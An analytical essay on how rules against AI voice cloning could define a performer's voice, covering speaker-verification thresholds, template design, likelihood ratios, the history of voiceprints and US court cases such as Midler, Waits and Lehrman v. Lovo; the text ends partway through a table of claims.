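# Defining and enforcing "do not reproduce this person" when a performer's voice varies widely

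## What a rule against reproducing a person has to decide

Generative speech models can produce new speech in a particular person's voice, often from a few seconds of audio. Performers, lawmakers and some developers want rules that stop models from doing this without permission. Such a rule has to define the voice of a protected person, meaning someone whose voice or likeness a model should not reproduce. For someone who talks in much the same way every day, one good recording may be almost enough to define it. The voices of actors, singers and voice artists are harder to define, because sounding different is part of their work.

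*Playing a Part* (Brown, Huh and colleagues, 2020) describes VoxMovies, a dataset of almost 9,000 utterances by 856 people, taken from film clips. It contains 24 utterances by the actress Anne Hathaway from five films. She sings in *Les Misérables*, reads in an English accent in *Becoming Jane* and argues heatedly in an American accent in *Ella Enchanted*. Each of these is a register, a recognisably different way of using the voice, and all of a person's registers together make up their range. Speaker-recognition software made far more errors on the film speech than on interviews. A developer who promises that a model will not reproduce Hathaway therefore has to say whether the promise covers her singing as well as her speech in interviews.

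### How a model copies a voice

In zero-shot voice cloning, the user gives a text-to-speech model some text and a reference clip, a short recording of the voice to imitate. The model returns the text spoken in that voice. "Zero-shot" means the model needs no training on that particular speaker. It has learned about voices in general from many other people's speech, and it applies that to the new clip.

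Qwen3-TTS, an openly licensed family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, can clone a voice from a clip of about three seconds. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes two ways to do this. In the first, the software converts the clip into a list of numbers that represents the speaker, and the model uses that list to guide the speech it generates. In the second, the user supplies the clip with its transcript, and the model continues from that example. The second method preserves more of the speaker's prosody (rhythm, emphasis and changes in pitch). In one version of Qwen3-TTS, the model then predicts 16 codes for every 80 milliseconds of speech, one mainly for content and 15 for acoustic detail, and a decoder turns the codes into sound.

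A reference clip thus conveys a way of speaking as well as an identity. In *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write speech generation as *y* ~ π(*y* | *x*, *a*). The model draws the output speech *y* from a probability distribution that depends on the text *x* and the clip *a*, which carries both the speaker's identity and prosody. OpenAI also warns customers in its custom voice documentation that the model copies "tone, cadence, energy, pauses, habits". Two clips of Hathaway, one from an interview and one from a musical, would probably yield rather different clones.

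Developers are now making the delivery of generated speech depend less on the reference clip. Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-TTS further so that its delivery would suit the text even when the clip was flat. Its score on a test of emotional speech rose from 18.5 to 81.2. Its automatically measured similarity to the reference speaker fell from 0.72 to 0.59 in English and by a tenth, to 0.67, in Chinese. A change in prosody alone can lower such a measure, but listeners' ratings of similarity also fell, from 4.00 to 3.80, so some of the loss is probably real. A user can therefore produce emotional speech from a clip of a calm interview, and software will tend to rate the result as less like the speaker.

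Cloning has also spread beyond text-to-speech programs. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) enabled a video generator to clone voices by adding one small layer and fine-tuning the model. OpenAI lets customers create a voice without an audio clip, from a written description of its accent, age, pitch, texture and pace. In principle, a user could work towards a performer's voice by description alone.

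### How software compares two voices

Speaker verification is the task of deciding by machine whether two recordings come from the same speaker. A neural network converts each recording into a speaker embedding, a list of numbers, and its training pushes recordings of one speaker close together and recordings of different speakers apart. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

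s(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Embeddings that point in the same direction score 1, and embeddings at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but if they had only two, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.8.

The system then needs a threshold, the score above which it treats two recordings as the same speaker. It can err by accepting two different people as one (a false match) or by failing to connect two recordings of one person (a missed match). Suppose that a developer tests ten pairs of recordings in which both come from the same speaker, and they score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.79, 0.76, 0.72, 0.66, 0.61, 0.52 and 0.38. Ten pairs from different speakers score 0.68, 0.63, 0.57, 0.49, 0.44, 0.40, 0.33, 0.27, 0.19 and 0.08. These invented scores give the following errors:

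| Threshold | Missed matches (of 10) | False matches (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 0 | 6 |

At a threshold of 0.60, both error rates are 20%, which is the system's equal error rate. Researchers use this rate to compare systems, and some also use the score where it occurs as their threshold. *Enkidu* (2025), a study of protection against voice deepfakes, does this. Other thresholds are also reasonable. A bank that identifies customers by voice has to worry most about false matches, whereas a developer who wants to block clones of performers may worry more about missed matches.

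Current systems do far better than the invented one on ordinary speech. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) report an equal error rate of 0.35% on a standard test built from celebrity interviews, using four seconds of audio from each recording. The rate was 1.06% on a harder list of pairs and 1.99% when they degraded the audio in 26 ways. Those distortions imitate noise, echoes and poor phone lines, but not acting.

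A similarity threshold is also meaningful only for the verification model that produced the scores. Mikheev and colleagues ran three verification models on the same clones from the smaller Qwen3-TTS model, and the average similarity to the reference clip was 0.68, 0.94 or 0.84, depending on the verifier. A rule that set the limit at 0.80 would treat the average clone as the speaker under two of the models and as someone else under the third. A threshold chosen for one test population might also not suit another. *Inquesto Score* (2026), a test protocol for voice agents, uses a threshold of 0.68 because that value accepted the enrolled voice and rejected every impostor in its own test set.

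To enforce a rule with these tools, a developer would store a template for each protected person, consisting of one or more embeddings that represent them. The speaker-tagging system in *Using the enrollment gallery as evidence* (2026) similarly stores embeddings from 12 to 60 seconds of speech per enrolled speaker and applies a single threshold to all of them. A minute of interview speech may well contain only one register. False matches also increase with the length of the list. If each comparison had a false-match rate of 0.35%, an unrelated voice checked against 1,000 protected people would produce 3.5 false matches on average. To reduce them, the developer would have to raise the threshold, and the system would then miss more genuine matches.

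### What the rule might protect

A rule could protect the physical voice, the sound a person's throat and mouth give to whatever they say. It could protect a manner of speaking, which includes accent, cadence and habits of emphasis. It could protect a character. Or it could protect the recordings themselves, regardless of how the output sounds.

There is little reason to separate the voice from the manner in most people's everyday speech, but performers separate them as part of their work. Hathaway keeps her vocal tract when she takes on an English accent and changes much of her manner, while an impressionist copies someone's manner with a different vocal tract. Steve Martin has an American accent in interviews and a comic French one as Inspector Clouseau in *The Pink Panther*, but Peter Sellers played Clouseau decades earlier, so a rule that protected Clouseau's voice would protect something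 that is not Martin's alone. Protecting a performer's recordings is different again, since a developer could clone a sound-alike (another person, or a synthetic voice made from another person, who sounds like the protected person) without using any recording of Hathaway.

Existing rules mix these objects, sometimes within one company. OpenAI tells customers who describe a voice in words not to request imitation of a named person, a public figure or a fictional character. Customers who upload a recording must also provide a second one in which the speaker reads a fixed sentence of consent, and the two voices must match. This requirement concerns who spoke in the recordings, so an impressionist who consented could perhaps satisfy it while imitating someone else's manner, although OpenAI's general ban on impersonation would still apply.

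### Where a rule can act

A system can first enforce the rule when it receives the text request. A filter can easily catch a famous name at that stage, but it has no voice to examine, and a user can describe an accent and a timbre without naming anyone.

A rule can also apply to the reference clip. The voice company ElevenLabs keeps a blocklist, which its *What are No-Go Voices?* describes as a safeguard against clones that "approximate the voices of prominent public figures". The word "approximate" leaves open how close a clone must be to be blocked. Consent checks also apply to the reference clip, but they need no list of protected people because they compare two recordings from the same customer. Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project* describes a check like OpenAI's, in which the recorded consent statement also serves to verify that the consenting person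 is the speaker in the training recordings.

A developer can also change the model itself. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a training method that aims to make the model respond in randomly varying voices when given a clip of someone who has opted out.

A developer can check the generated audio. In *VoxMel TTS Technical Report*, Guan, Ye and colleagues (2026) advise anyone who releases a cloning model like theirs to consider watermarks (signals hidden in the audio that software can detect later) and detectors of synthetic speech. Both can help establish that a machine made a recording, but not whose voice it imitates. For that, the developer would have to compare the audio with the templates. This comparison at least examines the register the user obtained, which may differ from that of the clip.

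After publication, enforcement falls to platforms and courts. In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the NO FAKES Act. McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) reports that the bill would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Removal comes late, but by then people can judge the recording in its context.

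Companies tend to combine several of these measures. ElevenLabs' *Safety* page describes layers of prevention, detection and enforcement, and says the safeguards will sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones. These layers also depend on the company controlling the service. Anyone can download Qwen3-TTS and run it privately, where checks on the request, the clip or the output happen only if that person installs them.

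### Narrow and wide definitions

Wherever the rule acts, its author has to choose how much of the performer's range to include. If a developer builds Hathaway's template from interviews and sets a strict threshold, the rule will catch clones of her interview voice but may miss her singing, her English accent and much of her shouting. More expressive models make the problem worse. In tests by Hu and colleagues, a threshold of 0.65 would have caught the average English clone from the original Qwen3-TTS, which scored 0.72, but missed the average clone from the expressive version, which scored 0.59.

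A narrow definition misses most of the performer's range, but widening it catches other people. The developer can widen it by lowering the threshold. In the invented example above, suppose the same-speaker pair that scored 0.38 is an interview and a song. A threshold low enough to match them also matches six of the ten pairs of different speakers. Using a separate template for each register avoids so low a threshold, but each added template gives strangers another chance to match, and nobody has recordings of a role that Hathaway has yet to play. Protecting her manner of speaking would catch even more people, since many people have an English accent.

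There are three main views about how to draw the line. On the first, a person's voice is a measurable pattern, and a model reproduces the person when its output is close enough to that pattern. On the second, identity is what listeners recognise, so a model reproduces the person when listeners take its output for that person. On the third, protection depends on consent, so a developer must not use a performer's recordings without permission, whatever the output sounds like.

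The measurement view and the listener view can lead to different conclusions about the same audio. In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) asked listeners whether a real recording of a public figure and a clone of that figure came from one person, and 41% of responses were "different". The baseline was about 31%, the share of "different" responses when both recordings were real but came from separate occasions. Even so, a clone made from a person's voice may not sound like that person to everyone.

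The same question applies to painters and writers whose work varies. Anyone writing a rule against imitating a painter, for example, must decide whether the early and late pictures count as one style. The most evidence is available for voice, because researchers have large collections of recordings labeled by speaker and, more recently, large sets of listener judgments to compare with them.

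## The view that identity is a measurable voice pattern

The measurement view is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A developer can run a similarity test on every reference clip and every output without asking anyone to listen. The same software gives the same clip the same score each time, so a performer, a developer and a regulator can all repeat a disputed comparison. Two juries might disagree about whether an advertisement imitates a singer, and either verdict would come long after the broadcast. A developer who has set a similarity threshold can apply it before releasing the audio.

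The test also takes little computation. *HyVox* (2026) describes a voice system for low-power chips whose embeddings have only 32 numbers each, so checking a clip against one enrolled speaker takes 32 multiplications and a sum. Checking it against a list of 1,000 people would take 32,000 multiplications, which is very little work for an ordinary server. Computing the clip's embedding takes more computation, but the system does that only once, however long the list is.

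This kind of list has a precedent in telephone security. *MCE 2018* (Shon, Dehak and colleagues, 2019) describes a challenge built from call-centre conversations, in which software had to decide whether a speaker was on a blacklist and, if so, which listed person it was. A blocklist for clones would also have to identify the performer, since she may have licensed her voice to some customers and not to others.

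### One template or several

The simplest definition is a single averaged template. HyVox cuts 60 seconds of a person's speech into 29 overlapping windows, computes an embedding *e* for each, and rescales the average to length 1:

*c* = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₂₉) / ‖*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*₂₉‖

The rule then blocks a clip *x* when its similarity to *c* reaches the threshold. Averaging is popular because an embedding from a few seconds of speech is noisy, and combining several cancels much of the noise. *Dictionary Attacks on Speaker Verification* (2022) notes that averaging often works better than comparing a clip with the most similar enrolled sample. This makes sense when someone's recordings differ mainly by accident, but voice actors change their voices deliberately, so the average of an interview and a cartoon villain performance may represent a voice the actor never uses.

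The alternative is to store one template per register, *t*₁ to *t*ₖ, and block the clip when the best match is good enough:

block *x* if max[s(*x*, *t*₁), …, s(*x*, *t*ₖ)] ≥ threshold

Taking the maximum is essential here because the three alternatives listed in *The SJTU X-LANCE Lab System for CNSRC 2022* (2022) all mix the registers together again. They are joining a speaker's recordings into one long recording, averaging the embeddings, and averaging the scores.

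An invented example shows the difference. Suppose a developer has ten recordings of a voice actor, nine from interviews and one of a character voice. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding has three numbers, and all nine interviews have the same one:

- interview: (1, 0, 0)
- character voice: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- a new clip of the same character, cloned by a user: (0.5, 0.7, 0.51)

The threshold is 0.75, which is plausible for some real software because it lies between the scores in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) for two strangers (0.605) and for two clips of one person (0.853). The nine interviews dominate the averaged template, which is about (0.997, 0.083, 0).

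| The cloned character clip compared with | Score | Result at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten recordings | 0.56 | passes |
| Interview template | 0.50 | passes |
| Character template | 0.86 | blocked |

The averaged template lets the clip through with a score below that of two strangers, even though the template includes a recording of that character. The maximum-score rule blocks the clip. Giving the two registers equal weight in the average would raise the clip's score to 0.76, just enough to block it. If the developer then added a third register with equal weight, say singing at (0.6, 0, −0.8), the score would fall to 0.51, because an average represents any one register less well as the range widens.

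Real speaker embeddings seem to group by manner of speaking to some extent. *Diagnose, Then Refine* (2026), a study of expressive speech synthesis, cites evidence that one speaker's embeddings can form separate clusters for different emotions. Among the systems it tested, CosyVoice2 produced emotional speech that was the most similar to the speaker's neutral recordings but the least similar to recordings in the same emotion. The choice of template can therefore change which system appears to copy a person most closely. Matching the template's register to the speech being tested also helps verification. In *InterBias-SV* (2026), a test of 12 speaker models on acted emotions, the average equal error rate for surprised speech was 17.0% with a neutral template and 11.6% with a surprised one.

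### The likelihood ratio

Both of these definitions rest on similarity, but the same similarity can mean different things. Morrison and Enzinger (2019), in *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison*, give the example of two recordings of men with an average pitch near 120 Hz. The match says little, because many men speak at about that pitch. Two recordings near 70 Hz are much stronger evidence of a single speaker, because so few men speak that low. A likelihood ratio takes account of how typical a voice is as well as how similar:

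LR = p(*E* | this person spoke) / p(*E* | someone else from the relevant population spoke)

*E* is what the examiner measured in the disputed recording. A ratio above 1 points to the voice being the protected person's, and a ratio below 1 points to it being someone else's.

In their worked example, Morrison and Enzinger simulate 100 recordings of a known speaker and 1,000 of other men. The disputed recording has an average pitch of 99 Hz. They estimate the probability of a pitch between 90 and 100 Hz as 0.0360 for the known speaker and 0.0066 for the others, a ratio of 5.45. The evidence is therefore 5.45 times as probable if the known speaker produced it as if another man did. The probability that he produced it also depends on the odds before the recording was considered. If the speaker must be one of 101 islanders, all equally likely at first, the odds against any one of them are 100 to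 1, and a ratio of 5 shortens them to 20 to 1. A cloning service with millions of users would usually start from much longer odds against a given clip imitating a given performer.

The likelihood ratio also depends on the statistical model. With the same simulated data, pitch bands 5 Hz wide give a ratio of 3.57, bands 1 Hz wide give 3.00, and smooth bell curves give 3.12. A rule that sets a limit on the ratio would therefore have to specify the model too. But it would not need a separate threshold for each verifier, because calibration turns each verifier's scores into likelihood ratios. This is usually done with a logistic regression fitted to pairs of recordings already known to come from the same speaker or different speakers. A limit of 100 would then mean roughly the same thing whichever verifier produced the score, as long as the calibration recordings resembled the clips that users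 submit.

A performer's range complicates both halves of the fraction. The top half needs a distribution of the person's own speech, which a wide range spreads out. Doubling the standard deviation of a bell curve halves its height at the centre, so a clip at the performer's most usual pitch would count half as much as before, while clips far from it would count for more. I think this is a strength of the method, because widening the definition gives less weight to clips of the performer's usual voice. The bottom half needs a relevant population, which forensic examiners commonly choose by the sex, language and accent they hear in the disputed recording. For a clone of Anne Hathaway's English accent, the developer would need recordings of Hathaway using that accent for the top half and of women with English accents for the bottom.

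The usual wording also fails for clones, because the protected person did not produce the speech. A developer would have to compare two different hypotheses, perhaps that a model imitated Hathaway and that it produced some other voice. The developer would also have to collect synthetic speech of both kinds to estimate the probabilities.

### The history of the voiceprint

People have trusted voice measurements more than the evidence justified before. A spectrogram is a picture of sound, usually with time on one axis, frequency on the other and shading to show the strength of each frequency. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Bell Laboratories in the 1940s. During the Second World War, Bell researchers C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp studied whether spectrograms could identify speakers on intercepted enemy radio.

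Gray and Kopp's classified 1944 report, "Voice Print Identification", was much more cautious than its title suggests. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, using archive material that came to light much later. Gray and Kopp called their work preliminary and warned that emotion, microphones, disguise and ordinary variation could all change one speaker's patterns. They wanted examiners to measure several features together and then listen to the recordings. They also proposed finding out how common each feature was among relevant speakers, so that a rare similarity would count for more than a common one. This is close to the reasoning behind the likelihood ratio. They reported no error rates, and there is no sign that anyone used the procedure successfully in the field.

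Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell Laboratories, revived the term in 1962 with a much simpler method. Examiners compared spectrograms of the same ten common words side by side, mainly by eye. Kersta reported that examiners identified the speaker correctly 99.65% of the time. The tests used isolated words recorded at about the same time, and they were closed-set, meaning the right speaker was always among the candidates. An examiner in a real case can't assume that the culprit is among the suspects.

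Later error rates were higher or covered only a minority of comparisons. A Michigan State University study of 34,996 comparisons found about 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations in conditions meant to resemble casework. Its researchers estimated that these would fall to 2% and 5% if examiners could decline to answer, but then only 74% of comparisons would produce a decision. A survey of 2,000 comparisons by FBI examiners, published in 1986, reported error rates of 0.31% for false identifications and 0.53% for false eliminations, but the examiners reached a decision in only 34.8% of cases. A filter on a cloning service has to handle every request, so error rates from the easiest third of cases would be of little use to its developer.

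Courts and scientists had begun to object by then. In *People v. King* (1968), seven defence witnesses disputed Kersta's claims, and Kersta conceded that his opinion was entirely subjective. The appeal court rejected the evidence. A committee of speech scientists argued in 1970 that spectrograms do not behave like fingerprints, and in 1979 the US National Research Council urged great caution in using them. Bonastre, Bimbot and colleagues concluded in *Person Authentication by Voice* (2003) that no scientific process could uniquely characterise a person's voice. In 2007 IAFPA, the professional association of forensic phoneticians, called the voiceprint method "without scientific foundation" in its *Resolutions*. Police practice has changed more slowly. Morrison and Enzinger cite a 2016 INTERPOL survey in which 21 of 44 law-enforcement agencies with speaker-recognition capabilities still used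 spectrographic comparison.

Most of this criticism concerns people comparing spectrograms by eye. Modern speaker verification doesn't depend on visual comparison, and researchers test it on thousands of pairs of recordings that they already know come from the same speaker or different speakers, so Kersta's failure does not refute it.

### Does good recognition show a unique voice?

Yang and colleagues argue that one of Kersta's mistakes has survived the change of method. Engineers still describe embeddings as unique voiceprints, and they often treat low error rates as support. The argument against this is that each utterance is a new event, shaped partly by constraints such as the size of the vocal tract and partly by the speaker's choices. One person's recordings therefore produce a spread of embeddings, and different people's spreads can overlap. A verification test shows how well the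 spreads separate for the speakers, microphones and styles in that test, but it doesn't show that each person has a fixed pattern that would appear in any recording.

Evidence from the embeddings supports this reading. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which x-vectors, a widely used kind of embedding, distinguished speakers well but also carried information about the words spoken, the recording channel and the length of the clip. They also warn against applying the low error rates from standard tests to other conditions. A low average error rate also doesn't guarantee accuracy for every speaker, since some speakers remained difficult to recognize across four generations of technology. Even a non-actor's voice can drift away from an old template. Queen Elizabeth II's vowels, for example, changed substantially between her Christmas broadcasts of the 1950s and those of the late 1960s and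 early 1970s.

*Human Voice is Unique* (Singh and Raj, 2025) makes the boldest case for uniqueness. It lists 44 measurable features, including pitch, speaking rate and the resonances of the vocal tract, and divides each into *q* levels, which gives *q*⁴⁴ possible combinations. It assumes that each of 10 billion people falls into one of these at random. The chance that anyone else shares a given person's combination is then about 1 in 100 billion with three levels per feature, and about 1 in 1,800 with two.

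These odds depend on two assumptions that I find hard to accept. The calculation treats the features as independent, yet the list contains both the first five resonances and their average spacing, which follows from them. More importantly for performers, it assumes that each person has one permanent combination, yet an actor can change the pitch, speaking rate, nasality and creak on that list between two takes. If people could vary 30 of the 44 features at will, only 14 would be left to tell them apart. With three levels each, these make about 4.8 million combinations, so roughly 2,100 people in 10 billion would share any given one. Nobody knows the right number of fixed features, and Singh and Raj acknowledge that nobody has mapped how far each feature varies across the population.

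### What a blocklist needs

A defender of measurement can grant all of this and keep the blocklist. A filter only has to score clones of protected people higher than most other audio, often enough to be worth running. It does not have to prove that only one person could have produced a clip. Yang and colleagues themselves say that assessing a speaker's identity does not require a unique voiceprint, and they accept that automatic systems pick up real information about speakers. A false match also does less harm at a cloning service, where it means a refused request that the user can appeal, than in court, where it may help convict someone. I think this reply answers the charge that a blocklist depends on the voiceprint myth.

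This view succeeds only for the kinds of speech on which someone has shown that the filter works. In 2003, Bonastre and colleagues listed what automatic speaker recognition usually needed: speakers who do not disguise their voices, enrolment speech recorded in conditions like those of the test, and thresholds set in similar conditions. They added that it works better when speakers cooperate and nobody uses speech synthesis. Systems have improved greatly since then, but a blocklist for performers still meets almost none of these conditions. The performers change their voices for a living, the output is always synthetic, and the user may be trying to get past the filter.

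The maximum-score rule helps only with registers that someone has enrolled. In the invented example, if the actor creates a second character with an embedding of (0.6, 0, 0.8), the new voice scores 0.60 against the interview template and 0.36 against the first character. Both scores are below the threshold, so the voice passes. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 would catch it, but would also match two strangers, who score 0.605 on the scale from which the example's threshold was taken. A likelihood ratio has a similar problem, because the developer has no recordings from which to estimate how probable the new voice is for that actor.

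A performer could reduce the gap by recording every voice she can do and adding more with each new role, but a user with an expressive model might produce a new voice before she did. A developer can therefore define by measurement only a set of recordings and a distance around each. A promise to block clips within those distances is precise and testable, but it covers less than a promise not to reproduce the person.

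## The view that identity is what listeners recognise

Courts have dealt with imitated voices for decades without defining a voice in advance. Judges and juries start from the disputed recording and ask whether people would recognise a particular performer in it. The performer doesn't need to enrol every voice she can do, because listeners can judge a recording even if it is in a register no developer has stored.

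In the United States, performers usually rely on the right of publicity, which lets a person whose identity has commercial value control its commercial use. It comes mostly from state law, so its scope varies by state. Copyright gives performers little help against imitators, because it protects a recording from being copied but lets anyone make a new recording that imitates it, however closely. A company that licenses a song and hires someone to sing it like the star therefore infringes no copyright, but Bette Midler and Tom Waits persuaded courts that it may still be liable to the star.

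### Midler's backup singer

In 1985 the advertising agency Young & Rubicam began a series of nineteen television commercials for Ford's Lincoln Mercury cars, using popular songs of the seventies. It wanted the original singers but hired sound-alikes in the ten cases where it could not get them. An agency employee telephoned Bette Midler's manager about "Do You Want To Dance". The manager asked whether it was for a commercial, then turned it down. The agency approached Ula Hedwig, who had sung backup for Midler for ten years.

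In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co* (1988), the appeals judge Noonan recounts that the agency played Midler's record to Hedwig and told her to "sound as much as possible like the Bette Midler record", apart from a few "aahs" that did not suit the commercial. People later told Midler that the commercial sounded exactly like her. Many of Hedwig's friends, and a personal manager in the entertainment business unconnected to Midler, thought Midler was singing. The agency had a licence for the song and used neither Midler's name nor her picture.

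The trial judge compared the advertisers' conduct to that of "the average thief" but found no legal principle against imitating a voice. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed. Midler could not use the California statute that gives people damages for commercial use of their "voice", because the voice in the commercial was Hedwig's. But she could sue under judge-made common law. Noonan held that sellers commit a tort (a civil wrong) when they deliberately imitate a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. He expressly declined to extend this rule to every imitation of a voice in advertising.

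The opinion thus gives two answers to whose voice is on a recording. Under the statute it was the voice of the singer who was recorded, but under common law the advertisers had appropriated part of Midler's identity without recording her. Noonan's argument for the common-law claim was partly economic. The agency had asked Midler to sing before looking for someone who sounded like her, so her voice must have been worth something to it. That value was what the market would have paid her to sing.

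He also relied on an earlier case about a racing driver, Lothar Motschenbacher. A cigarette commercial had shown Motschenbacher in his car, but his features were not visible. The advertisers had changed the car's number and added a spoiler, but they kept its colours and an oval medallion, and some viewers correctly inferred that he was driving. Noonan reasoned that a voice could identify a person more strongly than a car could, since it is much more personal.

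Nancy Sinatra had lost a similar suit against Goodyear. She claimed that the public associated the song "These Boots Are Made For Walkin'" and its arrangement with her, but Goodyear had paid for the right to use them. Midler claimed only her voice. The distinction between a voice and a song is clear enough in law, but listeners may find it harder to apply. Hedwig was imitating Midler's recording of a song, so the song itself could have reminded them of Midler.

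A jury awarded Midler $400,000 in October 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court Upholds Midler Copycat Ruling* (1992). She had sought $2.5 million from the agency and $10 million from Ford. The courts refused punitive damages, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in March 1992.

### Waits and the difference between voice and style

Tom Waits has a raspy, gravelly singing voice, and he had often said in interviews that musicians should not do commercials. According to *Waits v. Frito-Lay, Inc* (Boochever, 1992), the agency Tracy-Locke nevertheless based a radio commercial for SalsaRio Doritos on "Step Right Up", a 1976 Waits song that parodies sales patter. The agency first tried a respected singer with a deep, bluesy voice, but executives disliked the result. It then auditioned Stephen Carter, who had performed Waits's songs with his band for ten years and had perfected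 his imitation of Waits.

Carter sounded so much like Waits that the creative team "did a double take", and the musical director warned him that the resemblance would probably lose him the job. He was hired anyway. At the recording session, an executive producer asked him to imitate Waits less closely, but neither the client nor the creative team liked the result. The producer also recorded another singer as a precaution. Frito-Lay chose Carter's version after Tracy-Locke promised to cover any damages, and more than 250 radio stations broadcast it in September and October 1988.

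The companies argued that they had copied Waits's style, not his voice. They asked the trial judge to tell the jury that style means how a singer delivers a song, including its mood, phrasing, timing and loudness, and that nobody owns it. The judge refused. The appeals court saw no error, partly because Waits's lawyer had agreed that style was unprotected and partly because of another instruction the jury received. That instruction allowed the jury to find for Waits only if it concluded that people familiar with his voice who heard the commercial "believed plaintiff performed it". It was not enough that the commercial reminded them of him or that they thought the singer sounded like him.

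Asking whom listeners recognise is a practical way to separate voice from style without measuring either. Because Carter copied Waits's voice as well as his phrasing and mood, people who knew Waits's records thought they were hearing Waits. If Carter had copied only the phrasing and mood, they would probably have heard another singer doing a Waits number.

However, the instruction does not establish what made them think so. The companies' experts testified that recognition depends on what a listener expects and that a similar style makes it easier. Boochever replied that the law recognises no separation between a distinctive voice and an identifiable one. That may settle the legal point, but the experts could still be right about listeners. A fan who hears something close to "Step Right Up" expects Waits and may accept a poorer imitation than he would in a weather report. Boochever also left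 open whether the instruction was correct to require, in effect, proof of actual confusion, which *Midler* had not required.

The same jury applied a different test to a second claim, for false endorsement under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. It had to decide whether "ordinary consumers" would be confused about who sang and whether Waits endorsed the product. For this claim the jury could consider his singing style. The jury therefore judged one commercial by two recognition tests, with different listeners and different evidence, and found for Waits on both. Numerous witnesses supported his case by testifying that they had believed he was singing.

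For the voice claim, the jury awarded Waits $100,000 for the market value of his services, $75,000 for damage to his goodwill and future publicity value, and $200,000, more than half of the compensatory award, for injury to his feelings. Waits testified that he had spent days on the telephone telling friends that the singer wasn't him. The jury added $2 million in punitive damages. The appeals court upheld all of these awards and removed only a separate $100,000 for false endorsement, because it compensated him twice for the same services.

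The punitive damages depended on what the companies knew. Agency staff were familiar with *Midler*, which the court had decided three months earlier, and had warned Frito-Lay of the legal risk in using Carter. A developer could be in a similar position if it released a new preset voice after its own similarity check had flagged the voice as very close to a performer's.

### Distinctive and widely known for a performer with many voices

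In *Waits*, the trial judge told the jury that a voice is distinctive if it can be distinguished from other singers' voices and has qualities that identify it with a particular singer, and that it is widely known if many people across a relatively large area know it. The companies wanted to exclude singers recognised only by their own fans or by fans of one sort of music. Boochever rejected this because it would have left out many popular singers who are not superstars, and he observed that damages can reflect differences in fame.

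These definitions suit Waits, who was known for his gravelly voice. They are harder to apply to a voice actor who has played a cartoon villain, several video-game soldiers and the calm narrator of a nature series. The courts in *Midler* and *Waits* did not have to decide whether two very different registers from one performer count as the same voice, because each imitator copied a single register, and Hedwig worked from a single record.

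One possible reading is that a jury should consider only the register that someone imitated. The actor might then have a strong claim over the villain's voice, a weak one over the soldiers' voices and none over the narrator's, which sounds like many other narrators. This reading fits how the cases were argued and avoids the averaging problem of a single template, but it would leave part of the actor's range unprotected.

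Another difficulty is that people may recognise a voice without recognising the actor. Millions of children could know the villain and have no idea who plays him. The *Waits* instruction requires qualities that identify a voice with a particular singer, and a listener who thinks only of the villain has not obviously identified anyone real. *Motschenbacher* helps the actor somewhat, since viewers identified the driver indirectly, from his car, but they did identify him. If nobody identifies the actor from the villain's voice, the better claim may belong to whoever owns the character.

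Noonan also discusses an older case that comes closer to a character voice. Bert Lahr sued the makers of Lestoil, a household cleaner, over a commercial that paired a cartoon duck with an imitation of his voice. Lahr alleged that his delivery was distinctive in pitch, accent, inflection and sounds, and another federal appeals court held in 1962 that he had a valid claim for unfair competition. Much of what he described would count as style under the definition the *Waits* defendants proposed. So even the courts that sided with performers had no fixed boundary between voice and style.

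The requirement that a voice be widely known disadvantages versatile performers in another way. A hundred million people may have heard an actor in fifty roles without any one of her voices becoming famous. She is doing her job well by sounding different in each part, but this test protects her less than it protects a singer who sounds the same on every record.

### Clones sold under invented names

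New York's law offers a way to avoid the fame requirement. In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Oetken (2025) considered a suit by two New York voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, against the text-to-speech company Lovo. He was ruling on Lovo's request to dismiss the case before trial, so he had to take the actors' untested allegations as true.

According to the complaint, Lovo employees anonymously hired both actors through Fiverr, a freelance marketplace. They told Lehrman that his recordings were for research only, and told Sage that hers were test scripts for radio advertisements that nobody outside the company would hear. Lehrman received $1,200 and Sage $400. In 2023 the actors heard a podcast about the Hollywood strikes, partly narrated by a synthetic voice that sounded identical to Lehrman's. They found that Lovo was selling clones of their voices to subscribers as "Kyle Snow", allegedly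 the default voice, and "Sally Coleman".

Oetken's rulings on the main claims show how differently each area of law treats a voice.

| Claim | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York Civil Rights Law | Survived | The clones were plausibly recognisable as the actors |
| Contract | Survived | Lovo had allegedly agreed to limits on how it would use the recordings |
| State consumer protection | Survived | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights that it allegedly lacked |
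| Copyright in Sage's recording | Survived | Lovo allegedly used part of the recording itself in promotional material |
| Copyright in training data | Failed, with permission to amend | The complaint did not explain what training involved |
| Copyright in the clones' speech | Failed | Copyright law allows new recordings that imitate old ones |
| Trademark (Lanham Act) | Failed | The complaint did not show that the voices worked as brands, or identify false advertising the act covers |
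| Fraud | Failed | The claim largely repeated the contract claim, and the actors did not allege the right kind of loss |

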